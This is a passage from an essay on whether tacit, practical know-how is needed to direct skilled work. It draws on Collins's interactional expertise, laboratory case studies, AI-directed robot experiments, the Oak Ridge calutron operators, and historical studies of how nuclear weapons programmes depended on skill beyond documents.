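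Collins and Evans discuss later work by Ribeiro that seems to show that people more deeply immersed in practical matters understand them better. They reply that this is weak evidence against their hypothesis, because people closer to the work also hear more talk about it. The objection is fair, but it applies equally to the evidence for their hypothesis. Someone who spends ten years among physicists also sees a lot of apparatus, so it is hard to tell how much he learned from conversation alone.

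### Whether understanding needs a body

Some philosophers doubt that talk can supply this much understanding. Hubert Dreyfus argued for decades that computers could not be intelligent because they lacked bodies. For example, he said people understand a chair as something to sit on partly because their knees bend the right way. Douglas Lenat, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, offered as a counterexample Madeleine, a woman whom the neurologist Oliver Sacks described as almost totally disabled from birth but completely fluent in speech.

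Collins sided with Lenat on this point. He argued that a group's language depends on the bodies of its members, but that an individual can learn it without having a body like theirs. He imagined a lion cub that could converse and grew up among people. It would learn to recognise chairs and talk about them as people do, even though its legs were not suited to sitting in them, because most of its friends could sit.

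Selinger and Mix (2004), in *On interactional expertise*, replied that Collins had misunderstood embodiment. They also complained that his category was less useful because it treated activists, journalists, sociologists and some science administrators as equals in knowledge. In later exchanges, Dreyfus and Selinger pointed out that Madeleine did have a body, with a sense of front and back. Selinger also challenged Collins to show how something with no body could become fluent in any language. Theresa Schilhab asked how anyone could understand hammering without ever having seen a hammer or felt its weight on a thumb.

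The evidence from disability favours Collins, but not decisively. He and Evans admit that Sacks is an unreliable source on Madeleine because Sacks was writing for a different purpose. In 2007 they ran imitation games with people who had been blind from a very early age. They expected to find where the hypothesis failed and were surprised that they did not. They now think the hypothesis needs some modification, because certain conditions present from birth affect early brain development.

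They also concede that interactional expertise depends on practice. A community cannot develop a language for its work unless some of its members do the work, and an outsider who learned that language would lose or distort it without regular contact with them. A director who learned the language of a trade and then spent ten years at head office would gradually lose her grasp of it. So even if Collins is right that a delegator doesn't need hands, it still needs regular contact with people who do the work.

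### Bosses who can do the job

Research on managers in ordinary workplaces is less encouraging for directors without practical experience. In *Physician-Leaders and Hospital Performance*, Amanda Goodall (2011) studied the chief executives of the 100 top-ranked American hospitals in each of three specialties: cancer, digestive disorders, and heart care and surgery. She traced the careers of all 300 and found that hospitals run by physicians tended to rank higher (p < 0.001).

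Goodall says that this kind of comparison, made at a single time, does not establish that physicians are better leaders. The best hospitals may find it easier to attract physicians who want to run them. The result may also be only weak evidence against Collins, because no physician can do most of the jobs in a large hospital. A heart specialist who becomes chief executive has only interactional or referred expertise in cancer surgery. If physicians do make better chief executives, it may be because they have practised something close enough to the work they oversee.

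Artz, Goodall and Oswald (2017), in *Boss Competence and Worker Well-Being*, used surveys that asked American and British employees, among other things, whether their supervisor could do their job if necessary. The supervisor's technical competence was the strongest single predictor of job satisfaction. In the data that followed the same people over time, workers who stayed in the same job tended to become more satisfied when their supervisor's competence rose, so the result is unlikely to merely reflect some people being more cheerful than others. But workers who are happy for another reason may rate their boss more highly, and satisfied workers do not necessarily do better work.

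These studies compare managers who have practical experience with managers who have less of it, and they suggest that there is a difference between the two groups. They do not measure how much time the less experienced managers had spent with practitioners, so they cannot show that immersion fails to make up the difference. Rousse and Scapini raise a related worry about people who direct AI systems. They argue that the judgement needed to guide and assess the work comes from entry-level jobs and apprenticeships, which the same systems may erode.

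### Whether a language model has interactional expertise

Language models have gone some way towards meeting Selinger's challenge, since they have no bodies and write fluently. In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, Collins (2024) accepts that his theory in one sense supports recent AI, because it holds that language can carry an understanding of practice, so a model's lack of hands is not in itself an objection. He objects instead that the model learned its language from the internet and not by living in a social group.

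Other writers emphasize how much the written record contains. Vasilaki (2025), in *In Dialogue with Intelligence*, describes language models as a condensation of humanity's cultural and technical output, whose apparent intelligence emerges in dialogue. If that is right, a model has absorbed something of many more trades than any fieldworker could visit. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, say that large models let people use information that others have accumulated, as writing and print did before them. But they think it is a mistake to regard the models as intelligent agents. A technician can also get accumulated information from a library.

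Collins and Evans rank knowledge of a field's literature, which they call primary source knowledge, below interactional expertise. According to the notes in *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises* (2009), a reader of the literature may not know what is important to the field. Martin Weinel gives the example of Thabo Mbeki, then president of South Africa, who read scientific papers about the toxicity of AZT, a drug that reduces the transmission of HIV from mothers to babies. Mbeki barred its use for that purpose in the public health service. The papers were real, but most scientists accepted that the drug worked and that its benefits outweighed the risks. Weinel says the consequences were tragic for tens of thousands of babies.

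Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, argue that language models are in a similar position to Mbeki's when a subject is new. Collins once sent some gravitational wave physicists a professionally written paper that attacked their basic method. The physicists chose to ignore it, partly because they had never heard of the author or the journal. Collins and Thorne say that scientists learn to make such choices mostly through talk within small groups of experts, which models have no access to. They accept that a model might learn similar criteria from the statistics of what scientists write, but think this would be least reliable for new ideas, about which nobody has yet written much.

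In April 2025 Collins and Thorne tested 20 language models on a variation of a well-known puzzle. In the original, a contestant chooses one of three boxes, knowing that one holds a car and the others hold goats. The host opens another box to show a goat and offers the contestant the chance to switch. Switching raises the chance of winning the car from one in three to two in three. In the new version, the players are survivors of an apocalypse. All 20 models advised switching, and none considered that a survivor might prefer a goat. All ten people whose answers Collins and Thorne counted did consider it.

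A delegator could easily make this mistake. The models gave the standard answer to a familiar question and missed the detail that might have changed it. But the experiment is not clear-cut. Collins and Thorne discarded four of their 14 human replies. One was a bare "yes", the same answer the models gave, which they rejected because it came without an explanation. The puzzle also does not say which prize the contestant wants. Developers have since replaced the models of April 2025 with much stronger ones, so the failure is weak evidence of what a current model would do.

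Collins and Thorne expected later models to solve this puzzle, and said in advance that they would attribute this to people having written about it. On their account, models seem to get cleverer mainly because the written record improves, and models will keep failing at questions that nobody has discussed. A delegator has little reason to care whether a correct answer comes from the model's own intelligence or that of the people who wrote its training data. But if Collins and Thorne are right, a model should be more useful for directing established work than work at the frontier.

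They also accept that somebody could soon place a model among specialists such as gravitational wave physicists, where it might learn from their talk as Collins did. Like him, it would still lack a general apprenticeship in physics. Part of the disagreement is therefore about what talk models have been exposed to, which could change.

Collins and Evans suggest checking a person's claim to interactional expertise by asking whether she could pass an imitation game and how long she has spent with experts. Among people, the two usually go together, because hardly anyone could learn to pass by reading. A language model might pass without having spent any time with experts. A delegator would still need to know whether the model could notice, as Collins did with Barish, that an expert's reassurance depended on a configuration the prototype had never run in. An imitation game made up of general questions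 would not test that ability.

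## The view that unspoken skill can be written down or built into tools

A delegator might not need practical experience or years among practitioners if someone had already put the know-how into a document or a machine. On this view, most tacit knowledge is merely unwritten, and someone who makes enough effort can record it. When it can't be put into words, an instrument can make the judgement or a machine can perform the movement. Nature's *A little knowledge* (2014) reported an argument by James Revill and Catherine Jefferson that better communication was already making tacit knowledge explicit in the life sciences.

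Collins's study of the sapphire measurements is a useful test of this view. He wrote it to show the importance of personal contact, but he also described in detail what the contact had conveyed, so readers can ask how much of it needed a visit.

### The sapphire visits

To measure Q, a physicist hangs a small cylinder of crystal in a loop of thread, clamps the ends of the thread above it and pumps the air out of the chamber. She sets the crystal ringing with an electric field, switches the field off and uses a laser to follow the vibration as it dies away. But the crystal also loses energy to the thread, the clamp and whatever air remains, and if those losses are large, the measured Q is too low.

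Falsely high readings are unlikely, because hardly anything can keep a crystal ringing by accident. A high reading was good evidence that the experimenter had done the work well, but a low one could mean poor technique or a poor crystal. Western physicists could not tell which explained their own low readings. Collins reports that the Moscow group apparently let people think it might have special crystals developed for military purposes.

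In the summer of 1998, members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow, and a Moscow physicist whom Collins calls "Checkhov" then spent a week in Glasgow. Nobody measured a high Q on either visit. Checkhov left a crystal behind, and the Glasgow group spent three weeks trying 20 ways of hanging it without getting a Q much above 20 million. When they wrote to him about it, he looked in the Moscow notebooks and found that the crystal was not as good as he had told them.

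The Glasgow physicists still believed Checkhov, although they had never seen anyone measure a high Q. They had watched him work and found that when he predicted a change would make a reading worse, it did. Collins argues that this trust mattered as much as any technique, because it kept them trying. During Checkhov's second week in Glasgow, they spent 90 hours in the laboratory and finally measured a high Q. A member of the group later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

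Much of what Checkhov showed the Glasgow group was simple. They had been pumping out the chamber for about two and a half hours before each run. He pumped for half as long, accepting a poorer vacuum and keeping the best vacuum for the final measurement, which left time for many more runs. He also used fine Chinese silk instead of their steel piano wire. Tungsten wire could give a still higher Q, but nobody could describe how much polishing it needed.

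Choosing the grease was less simple. The Russians had written in their book that a film of fat between thread and crystal was important, and had even suggested pork fat, but the Glasgow group had used a laboratory grease. Checkhov sometimes used lard and sometimes ran the thread across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The group adopted the ear method, found that only some people's skin was suitable, and began to note in the laboratory records whose grease was on which thread. The account in Nature presents skin grease as the missing secret, but according to Collins, Checkhov used lard and skin grease interchangeably.

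Collins has since written down nearly all of this. A reader of his article knows to use a short silk thread, to grease it, to save the best vacuum until last and to keep going for days. Western laboratories might have saved years if the Moscow group had published the same few pages. This is only a guess, since the physicist who succeeded at Stanford had been present during Checkhov's visits, but it favours the view that much tacit knowledge is merely unwritten.

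Collins did not grade his five reasons for silence by how well a better manual would cure them. His descriptions suggest the following answers.

| Why the knowledge goes unspoken | Example from the sapphire work | Would a better manual cure it? |
|---|---|---|
| Concealed: the expert keeps it back, or the journal has no room | Using a poorer vacuum for trial runs | Yes, if the expert is willing |
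| Mismatched salience: expert and learner attend to different things | Hanging the crystal from a very short thread | Yes, once somebody finds out what readers miss |
| Ostensive: easy to show but not to describe | How much grease to leave on the thread | Only in part |
| Unrecognised: the expert does not know that it matters | Perhaps some of the choice of thread and grease | Not until somebody notices it |
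| Uncognised: people do it with no idea how | None, since both groups shared the general language of science | No |

The examples fit the categories less neatly than the table implies. Collins puts the vacuum and thread length under concealment, mismatched salience or both, and he puts the grease under three categories.

The ostensive case, where a skill is taught by showing, is harder to settle than it looks. After one disappointing run, a Glasgow physicist judged by eye that the band of grease on the crystal had slightly too little grease, but he could not have said how much it needed. A reader who knew that the amount mattered could still vary it and see when the Q rose. This would take her many hours, while a visitor could show her in minutes, and she would need to be sure that a high Q was possible.

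Unrecognised knowledge could stay out of the manual for a long time. In an earlier version of the paper, Collins gives the example of the varnish that Stradivari passed on to his apprentices. Some three centuries later, people had only just recognised the varnish's importance.

Collins also proposed that scientists report how difficult an experiment was, which would be an easy way to improve the written record. In his imagined example, a group reports that its first success took about 165 runs over 17 months and that a new sample now takes about seven runs of two hours each. The veterinary surgeon's rule about how often to repeat a failed search is similar advice. Such figures would help a delegator judge whether a technician on his twentieth failure is incompetent or making normal progress.

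### The bread-making machine

Skill that a manual cannot fully convey might still be built into a machine. The best-known example comes from Ikujiro Nonaka and Hirotaka Takeuchi's management book *The Knowledge-Creating Company* (1995). Engineers were developing a home bread-making machine, but their first prototype made poor bread. A master baker could not tell them what they needed to know, so a team member apprenticed herself to him and noticed that he twisted the dough as well as stretching it. Nonaka and Takeuchi say that this was the secret of tasty bread, and that the baker's tacit knowledge ended up in the machine and its manual.

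Gourlay, in *Conceptualizing knowledge creation*, doubts this. He says the taste of bread depends on the ingredients, the maturing of the dough and the baking, but not on the kneading, so the twist may have mattered little. The engineers changed many other things during a long development, and people often misjudge which change made the difference. If kneading really was the problem, the apprenticeship may have helped, but the published account is too vague to show that it did.

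Collins and Ribeiro (2007), in *The bread-making machine*, tested the claim by making bread with and without a machine and comparing what people did in each case. They relied on a distinction that Collins had drawn with the philosopher Martin Kusch between "mimeomorphic" actions, which people try to do the same way every time, and "polimorphic" actions, which people have to do differently in different circumstances. The software-testing site DevelopSense gives Collins and Kusch's example of a mimeomorphic action, a golf swing. A machine can copy mimeomorphic actions much more easily than polimorphic ones.

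Collins and Ribeiro concluded that the bread machine copies only the mechanical side of a few of the baker's actions. The people who use it supply the rest, and a master baker doesn't need their contributions. For instance, a baker can adjust a dough that feels too wet, whereas a machine's user weighs out the quantities in the manual. Collins and Ribeiro call the machine a "social prosthesis", which works because people have rearranged things around it, and they deny that it contains the baker's tacit knowledge.

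They are probably right about where the knowledge is, but a delegator may not care. If the café owner bought a bread machine, her kitchen hand would not have to judge the dough or decide when to take out the loaf. Gourlay repeats another writer's comparison with flight, which people achieved by changing the problem after attempts to imitate birds had failed. Likewise, nobody needs to write down a skill if there is another way to get the result. But the owner would be limited to the kinds of bread the machine can make, and if the loaves began to fail, she would know no more about bread than before.

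### The calutron operators

An impressive example of unskilled people running demanding equipment comes from the Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, during the Second World War. The plant separated two forms of uranium in machines called calutrons, and each operator adjusted knobs on a control panel to keep the output up. In Y-12's *Operating Oak Ridge's "Calutrons"* (2007), Theodore Rockwell, an engineer at the plant, calls the process complicated and tricky. At Berkeley, where Ernest Lawrence's laboratory had developed it, only people with doctorates could run the original machines.

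Kenneth Nichols, the army officer who supervised the plant, worried that it might need hundreds or even thousands of PhDs, according to ANS Nuclear Cafe's *General Kenneth Nichols and the Manhattan Project* (2025). Instead, the company that ran it, Tennessee Eastman, trained young women, many of them straight from high school, without telling them that they were working with uranium. Explore Oak Ridge's *Who Were the Calutron Girls of Oak Ridge* quotes one operator recalling a manager who said he could train them to do what was needed but could not tell them what they were doing.

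Experts had done a great deal of work first. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Wallace Reynolds's, Duane Sewell's, and Elmer Kelly's Interview* records three Berkeley men's recollections from 1965. Their laboratory employed about 1,250 people at its wartime peak, roughly 250 of them at Oak Ridge, where Reynolds says they were "the developers, the explainers" and much else. The laboratory tested prototypes before the plant used them. Sewell worked for ten to twelve days on inspection procedures for one batch of new units, and the procedures became a thick book of checks.

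The operators could be novices because they relied on many more experienced people. Lawrence's own team ran each new unit until they had found out how to operate it, and Tennessee Eastman trained the women to take over only after that. Rockwell served on a "Tiger Team" that dealt with problems in the plant, according to the museum's *Theodore Rockwell's Interview (2005)*.

Like the laser builders, the physicists did not fully understand their own device, the calutron. Another history from Y-12 calls the theory of its operation "somewhat nebulous even today" and says that the designers relied mainly on how much material they collected. But gaps in the experts' understanding mattered much less for the operators, who received a machine that experts had already got working, than for the laser builders, who had to build one from someone else's description.

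The plant is best known for a contest in which the operators reportedly beat the scientists. Nichols recalled telling Lawrence that the women were outproducing his PhDs. Lawrence thought he was crazy until they checked and found it was true, then said his men were not trying. Nichols told him to make them try, and the women won. Nichols thought they won because they had been "trained like soldiers", while the scientists kept stopping to investigate small movements of the dials. The Department of Energy adds that when something went wrong, the operators simply alerted a supervisor.

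The evidence for this story is weaker than its popularity suggests. ANS Nuclear Cafe quotes Nichols but gives no output figures and does not say how many machines were involved or for how long. The accounts also differ on location, since the Tennessee Encyclopedia places the losing scientists at Berkeley, while Nichols seems to have been describing units at Oak Ridge. Rockwell provides some separate support. He remembered PhDs who tried to improve an operator's settings and made them worse, but he was speaking about 60 years later.

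The operators were probably at least as good as the scientists at steady production, though nobody can say how much better, if at all. Steady production was also only part of what the plant needed. A scientist who investigates a fluctuation loses output that day but may discover how to increase it later. Reynolds says his laboratory kept improving the process throughout, because a ten per cent gain on one unit was worth having on all of them.

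### Recording laboratory work

A more recent approach is to record everything skilled people do and look for what matters afterwards. Biologists have published films of their techniques in the journal JoVE since 2006, and have shared and discussed written procedures on the website Protocols.io since 2014. Carl Zimmer described a more ambitious attempt in The New York Times (August 2026). A start-up called Transfyr has scientists wear small cameras on headbands and narrate their work into microphones, while three more cameras film each bench. AI models identify the equipment and write a description of every few seconds of video. The system also tracks the batch numbers of the gloves, in case fumes from them affect the experiment.

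Transfyr's cameras seem to have recorded a clear case of unrecognised knowledge. Charlie Low, a technician known for her "magic hands", was extracting RNA from cells. One step called for a 90-second reaction, but she let it run for 120 seconds because she started her timer after the reaction had begun. The extra time turned out to improve the experiment, but she couldn't have written it in a manual or told a visitor about it because she didn't know she was doing it.

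This is a strong argument for the view, but it is one example, from a company that had just announced $25 million in funding. The only other measurement in The New York Times is that one researcher took six hours over a procedure that took another eight, which does not show who did it better. Brian Nosek, an expert on replication who is not involved with the company, suggested testing this properly by tracking half the experiments in 50 laboratories, leaving the other half untracked and comparing their progress.

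A recording also shows far more differences than anyone can investigate. If the system compared 100 details that had no effect, about five would still seem to matter by the usual statistical standard. Somebody would have to vary each suspicious detail on purpose, as Checkhov did with his threads, and deciding which to try first takes some knowledge of the field. Collins told The New York Times that he was optimistic about the project because molecular biology is a mature field. He expected much less from it in fields where scientists do not even agree on which experiments are worth doing.

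### A robot laboratory run by a model

Another option is to do without the technician's hands as far as possible. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, which builds automated laboratories, had GPT-5 design biology experiments to find a cheaper mixture for making a protein outside living cells. The model sent its designs from San Francisco to Ginkgo's robots in Boston, according to Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*. The researchers chose a protein that glows green, so it was easy to tell whether an experiment had worked.

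The robots tested more than 36,000 mixtures in two months. GPT-5 took about an hour to analyse each set of results and propose the next mixtures. By the end, the cost of making the protein was about 40% below a benchmark from a Stanford laboratory. Joy Jiao, who leads life sciences research at OpenAI, said she had not known at the beginning whether they could design a single experiment.

This is evidence that a model can direct physical work through machines without hands-on experience, but it is unclear how much of the saving was due to the model. The benchmark came from another laboratory's earlier work, not from human scientists with the same robots and 36,000 attempts, and with that many attempts even a mediocre designer might find something good. The task also suited automation unusually well, because each experiment was a variation on the last and the glow provided a quick test of the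 outcome.

People still set the objective, chose the protein and supplied the reagents. Once, when they gave GPT-5 some new reagents, it included so many that the design called for a negative amount of water. Ginkgo's technicians saw the problem and ran the experiments anyway, at a slightly larger total volume. According to DevelopSense, Collins and Kusch call this sort of thing "repair", meaning that people make up for what machines lack, often without thinking much of it. A newer model might not make the same mistake, and a simple check on the numbers would catch it, but the technicians also worked out what the design was meant to do.

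In March 2026, Ginkgo opened the service to experiments from researchers anywhere, with prices starting at $39 a run. For procedures the robots can carry out, a delegator no longer needs to find a skilled person.

### The skills that tools create

Tools like these remove the need for some tacit knowledge, but people develop new skills in using them. Rockwell said that the calutron operators had "a feel for it" that the more highly trained men lacked, and compared them to a country boy who knows no engineering but can tune an old car with his fingertips. If he was right, the operators could do their job without much of the physicists' know-how, but they developed a new kind that the physicists did not have. People can also develop their own know-how when following a written procedure. Transfyr's co-founder called the variation among well-trained scientists doing the same experiment "pretty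 jaw-dropping", and Low's late timer was her own habit within a standard method.

This objection defeats the claim that enough effort will make all skill explicit. It does less damage to the claim that tools make delegation easier, because the skill of using a tool may be much easier to acquire than the skill it replaces. Tennessee Eastman could train high-school graduates to run calutrons, but would never have found enough physicists to do the job.

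But training operators did not prepare the plant for every failure. In a January 1965 interview published by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Nichols recalled a time when the process was in trouble, "with nothing coming out of the spout". He and his superior, General Leslie Groves, had to choose between the advice of two eminent men from industry. Charles Thomas, who had examined the plant as an outsider, recommended a change. Tennessee Eastman's leading man wanted to carry on and was sure he could make the process work. Two senior scientists, James Conant and Richard Tolman, investigated and advised that Thomas was right. Nichols thought the Eastman man was at least as outstanding as Thomas, but "dead wrong on this one".

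## Whether designs and documents are enough: nuclear weapons

The calutron operators at Oak Ridge separated uranium for an atomic bomb, but somebody still had to design the weapon. Edward Teller recalled that Eugene Wigner, a physicist who later won a Nobel Prize, advised him not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because putting a bomb together would be "easy and obvious" once there was enough nuclear material. If Wigner was right, a delegator with the material and a good set of documents could simply hand both to competent staff.

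MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that tacit knowledge is crucial to developing nuclear weapons. If designers stopped work for perhaps two generations and trained no successors, the bomb would in a sense have been uninvented. Engineers could make one again, but they would have to reinvent much of it, even if diagrams and instructions had survived.

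The study, reprinted in *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie 1996), draws on the history of the wartime laboratory, interviews with weapons designers, and the spread of nuclear weapons to other states.

### The wartime laboratory

By the spring of 1943 physicists understood the basic science of the bomb fairly well. Robert Serber, a theoretical physicist, gave the first recruits to Los Alamos five lectures that covered the main idea and much of the mathematics. A year earlier Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's future director, had written that three experienced people and perhaps as many younger ones could probably solve the theoretical problems. The first plans for the laboratory provided for 43 people, five of them secretaries. Less than three years later it had about 3,000 technical staff.

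Most of the unexpected work was practical. The physicists had assumed that they could buy one major component from the armed forces, but nobody made anything suitable, so they had to design it themselves. They hired an entomologist and other biologists who were good at handling tiny samples. A team that may have included the most talented physicists ever to work in one place made poor progress on one problem because its approach was "too formal and mathematical". Geoffrey Taylor, a British scientist with long experience of the relevant physics, supplied in conversation most of the simple, intuitive ideas that gave them a real understanding of it. In an article for The Independent, MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote that technological skill was just as important as knowledge of nuclear physics.

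The growth of the Los Alamos laboratory shows that its founders badly underestimated the job, but a large staff is not evidence that the work depended on tacit knowledge. Some of the growth came from a decision to purify material there instead of elsewhere. The laboratory's worst crisis, in 1944, arose from a property of one of its materials that nobody had yet measured, but that could be written down as a figure once someone had measured it.

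MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that the physicists may have lacked only explicit knowledge from other fields, such as metallurgy and engineering. They think the historical record suggests otherwise, but they call this conclusion tentative because historians of the project had not been asking the question. Either way, a delegator could easily repeat the mistake of Wigner, who knew one part of the subject extremely well and assumed the rest was routine.

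### What the designers said

MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of weapons laboratories, mostly at Los Alamos and Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, in California. The interviewers, who had no security clearance, asked how designers worked and what sort of knowledge they used. They did not ask about the features of particular weapons.

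By the late 1980s the designers had some of the fastest computers in the world. Their programs, which they called codes, typically ran to between 100,000 and a million lines. The designers said they still needed personal judgement, even with so much explicit knowledge. The codes left out some of the physics, and the designers adjusted them to agree with the results of earlier nuclear tests. They regarded a prediction as pretty good if the measured yield came within 25% of it.

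A computer code could correctly predict a test result and still be unsound. Sometimes nobody knew why the prediction was right. A test measured the combined effect of many processes, so several models could fit the same result. One designer pointed out that a model might work in one set of circumstances and be completely wrong in another, and "you don't know what those circumstances are".

Experienced designers therefore relied on a feel for which parts of a code to trust and which approximations were safe. One of them tried to put all this into a classified textbook but could not. "It's too dynamic," he said. According to the interviewees, a new designer needed five years to become useful, even with a background in the relevant physics, and perhaps ten years to train fully. One interviewee thought the United States had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s, and another thought it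 had about seventy. Newcomers learned by working alongside senior colleagues, who also reviewed their proposals harshly. One designer told the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson that perhaps one proposal in twenty reached a test, and that he had seen men in tears.

The unfinished textbook is the most striking testimony, but "too dynamic" is ambiguous. The designer may have meant that nobody could put the knowledge into words, or that it changed faster than he could revise the chapters. In the second case, his readers would have had an out-of-date textbook, which is much better than none.

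The people who manufactured the weapons also had to supply knowledge that the documents lacked. According to a passage that MacKenzie and Spinardi quote, documentation had never been exact enough to guarantee an identical product, and workers in the plants learned to fill the gaps. The passage describes specifying everything involved in manufacture as "an infinite task", a view similar to Ryle's of his chess maxims.

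Many of the designers opposed a ban on nuclear testing, which gave them a reason to emphasise their own judgement. If computers could not replace experience, the case for more tests was stronger. MacKenzie and Spinardi reply that neither the minority who favoured a ban nor the laboratories' computer specialists denied the importance of tacit knowledge, though the specialists might have been expected to defend their programs as adequate.

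This reply is reasonably convincing for the weapons the interviewees had worked on. Those were sophisticated designs with little margin for error, and nearly all the designers had spent their careers on them. Simpler weapons tolerate more error, so a first weapon may require much less judgement than the interviews suggest.

### Programmes that set out to copy

The spread of nuclear weapons is better evidence about a country's first weapon. If explicit knowledge is enough, a country with the material and a detailed description of a working bomb should be able to copy it easily. If it isn't, copying the bomb should take about as much effort as developing the original, and the copy may differ from it. The table gives the chronology that MacKenzie and Spinardi compiled for the five best-documented programmes.

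| Programme | What it had from an earlier programme | Staff with direct design experience | Years from start to first test |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Nothing | None | 3 |
| Soviet Union | A detailed diagram and description | None | 4 |
| Britain | A working manual, compiled from memory | Yes | 5 |
| France | No known design | None known | 5 |
| China | Some shredded but legible data | None known | About 9 |

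The Soviet Union tried to copy the American bomb from documents alone. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team at Los Alamos who was spying for Moscow, provided a diagram and description of it. The leaders of the Soviet project were already working on their own design but decided that a copy would be safer. When Yuli Khariton, who was in charge of the design, asked for 70 people, an official asked why he needed so many, but he eventually needed many times that number. Khariton later said that Soviet scientists and engineers "had to do all the same calculations and experiments".

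Some of that repetition may have been caution, because the project's leaders worked for Stalin and had good reason to check documents that came from a spy. But caution does not explain why the engineering caused more trouble than the physics. The scientists had little experience of production, and in 1948 the project brought in a senior mechanical engineer as Khariton's deputy.

More than twenty members of Britain's wartime team had worked at Los Alamos, and they helped write a manual meant to spare the country "all the laborious Los Alamos work". They could describe the bomb's components clearly but knew much less about how to make some of them. In 1944 British planners expected their whole atomic research establishment, including its work on reactors, to need fewer than 400 staff. By the start of 1952 the programme had more than 5,000 non-industrial staff, over 1,000 of them working on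 weapons.

MacKenzie and Spinardi slightly overstate the case when they say that the British found they could not duplicate the American bomb. The first major change to the design came from a safety decision. The Americans had assembled their bomb on the ground, but the British wanted to finish assembling theirs in flight. Because the British wanted a slightly different bomb, their project is not a clean test of whether copying is possible.

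The British case also fits poorly with the view that skill passes only from practitioner to learner. Britain had practitioners but took longer to build a bomb than the Soviet Union, which had none. Britain's smaller budget and the reluctance of other parts of its government to release skilled staff may also explain the delay. Still, contact with people who had done the work did not bring the rapid success that the Glasgow physicists had after Checkhov's second visit.

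Pakistan may have had the most direct help. American officials said that China gave it the detailed design of a weapon that had already passed a test, and that Pakistani engineers still needed several years to master the design. One official reportedly said that having a "cookbook design" does not mean you can make a cake at the first attempt. The programme was secret, so outsiders can hardly check these claims.

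The main evidence against MacKenzie and Spinardi is that every overseas programme they discuss seems to have succeeded in its first test, usually without any contact with people who had designed a bomb before. Livermore could read Los Alamos's documents, yet its first tests went badly, and the first explosion was so weak that it left the test tower standing. However, Livermore had deliberately avoided copying Los Alamos, so its failures do not show that the documents were inadequate, and may even suggest that it should have followed them.

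The time each country took is also a poor measure of how hard the design was, because all of these countries were producing their nuclear material while they worked on the weapon, and they differed in spending and urgency. MacKenzie and Spinardi say that nobody can infer from the record how long it takes to design a weapon. They also note that three of the four countries known to have followed the United States from atomic to hydrogen bombs did so faster than it had. Tacit knowledge may therefore matter most for the first weapon.

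Good documents helped nuclear weapons programmes learn what to aim for and which approaches to avoid, but they did not enable a small staff to build a bomb by following instructions. The countries that succeeded had large organisations that could experiment, find out why something had failed and try again. This record does not establish that a programme also needs practitioners.

### Buying the equipment

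Later programmes could buy much of what earlier ones had to invent. The best test of whether such purchases make tacit knowledge unnecessary is Iraq's programme, which international inspectors examined in detail after the 1991 Gulf War. The Iraqis had searched the published literature thoroughly, obtained computer programs and bought specialised equipment from companies in several Western countries. They had plenty of money and a fairly large number of trained scientists. The programme seems to have begun in the mid-1970s but had not produced a weapon by 1991.

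MacKenzie and Spinardi quote an assessment that a "lack of skilled personnel" was the programme's critical weakness. The designers had produced at least five versions of the design. An American weapons designer judged each an improvement on the last, but none was finished and practical. The version they were considering was so sensitive that one inspector said he "wouldn't want to be around if it fell off the edge of this desk".

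Iraq's failure to build a nuclear weapon cannot be blamed on missing skill alone. Israel bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981, forcing the country to turn to a harder method of producing nuclear material. It never had enough of this material, so it could not have finished a weapon even with excellent designers. But if published documents and purchased equipment had been enough, Iraq should at least have had a complete design. The tools it bought did part of the job, and the Iraqis still had to work out the rest.

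MacKenzie and Spinardi give three reasons not to exaggerate the barrier. The first is that people in later programmes know a bomb can be built, which helps them to persist and to get funding. Before 1945, French, German and Soviet scientists were much less confident of this than the British and Americans. Britain's success in 1952 then undermined the belief in France that only a superpower could build a bomb.

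Their second reason is that people can acquire relevant skills elsewhere, most obviously in civilian nuclear power and ordinary military engineering. South Africa's engineers gained general competence from foreign cooperation on nuclear power, although that cooperation did not directly help its weapons programme. A delegator might therefore find technicians who already have most of the know-how, even if none of them has ever worked on a weapon.

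Finally, there may be cruder routes to a weapon. All the well-documented programmes wanted a modern arsenal, so their first bombs were more ambitious than a single crude device would need to be. Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, argued in the 1970s that people who somehow obtained the material could do the rest with readily available equipment and knowledge. He later co-wrote a less alarming analysis, which said the work would require experts in several quite different fields, and that even the operations the literature describes plainly were unlikely to go smoothly for someone without experience of them. As far as is known, nobody has tried such a route, and MacKenzie and Spinardi say they cannot rule it out.

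### Three physicists and a library

The United States government had already tested how far documents alone could take a small team. In 1964 Livermore asked two young physicists, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a "credible" nuclear weapon from public sources. Robert Selden joined them the following year, and Pipkorn later left for another job at the laboratory. According to National Security Archive (2025), a collection of newly released documents with commentary, the organisers wanted to know whether a small country could do the same. They called the project the Nth Country Experiment because nobody knew which country would be next to acquire the bomb.

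The three had received their doctorates in 1964 and knew little about the relevant physics. They chose the harder of the two types of bomb that the United States used in 1945, partly because it was a more interesting problem. They were expected to take a year but did not submit a final design until December 1966, after about three person-years of work, nearly half of it spent writing reports. In April 1967 the laboratory gave them the result of a hypothetical test, and the organising committee baked a cake with the words "Welcome to the Club".

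The experiment is weaker evidence against MacKenzie and Spinardi than it first appears, because it covered only a small part of making a weapon. Three beginners with a library seem to have done in a few years what the sociologists say takes a large organisation and a great deal of experience. But *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment* (Dobson, Selden and Frank, 1969) explains that the organisers excluded the production of nuclear material, engineering and fabrication, so nobody built anything. The final test was a written reply from laboratory staff, who told the physicists to assume that their device had been tested.

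The physicists delegated calculations and experiments by describing them in writing, and Livermore's staff sent back the results. The physicists did not receive the codes used for computer calculations. The rules required the staff to use only what was available in the open literature, but the laboratory found and trained competent technicians for the physicists and worked out whether strange results were due to clumsy work.

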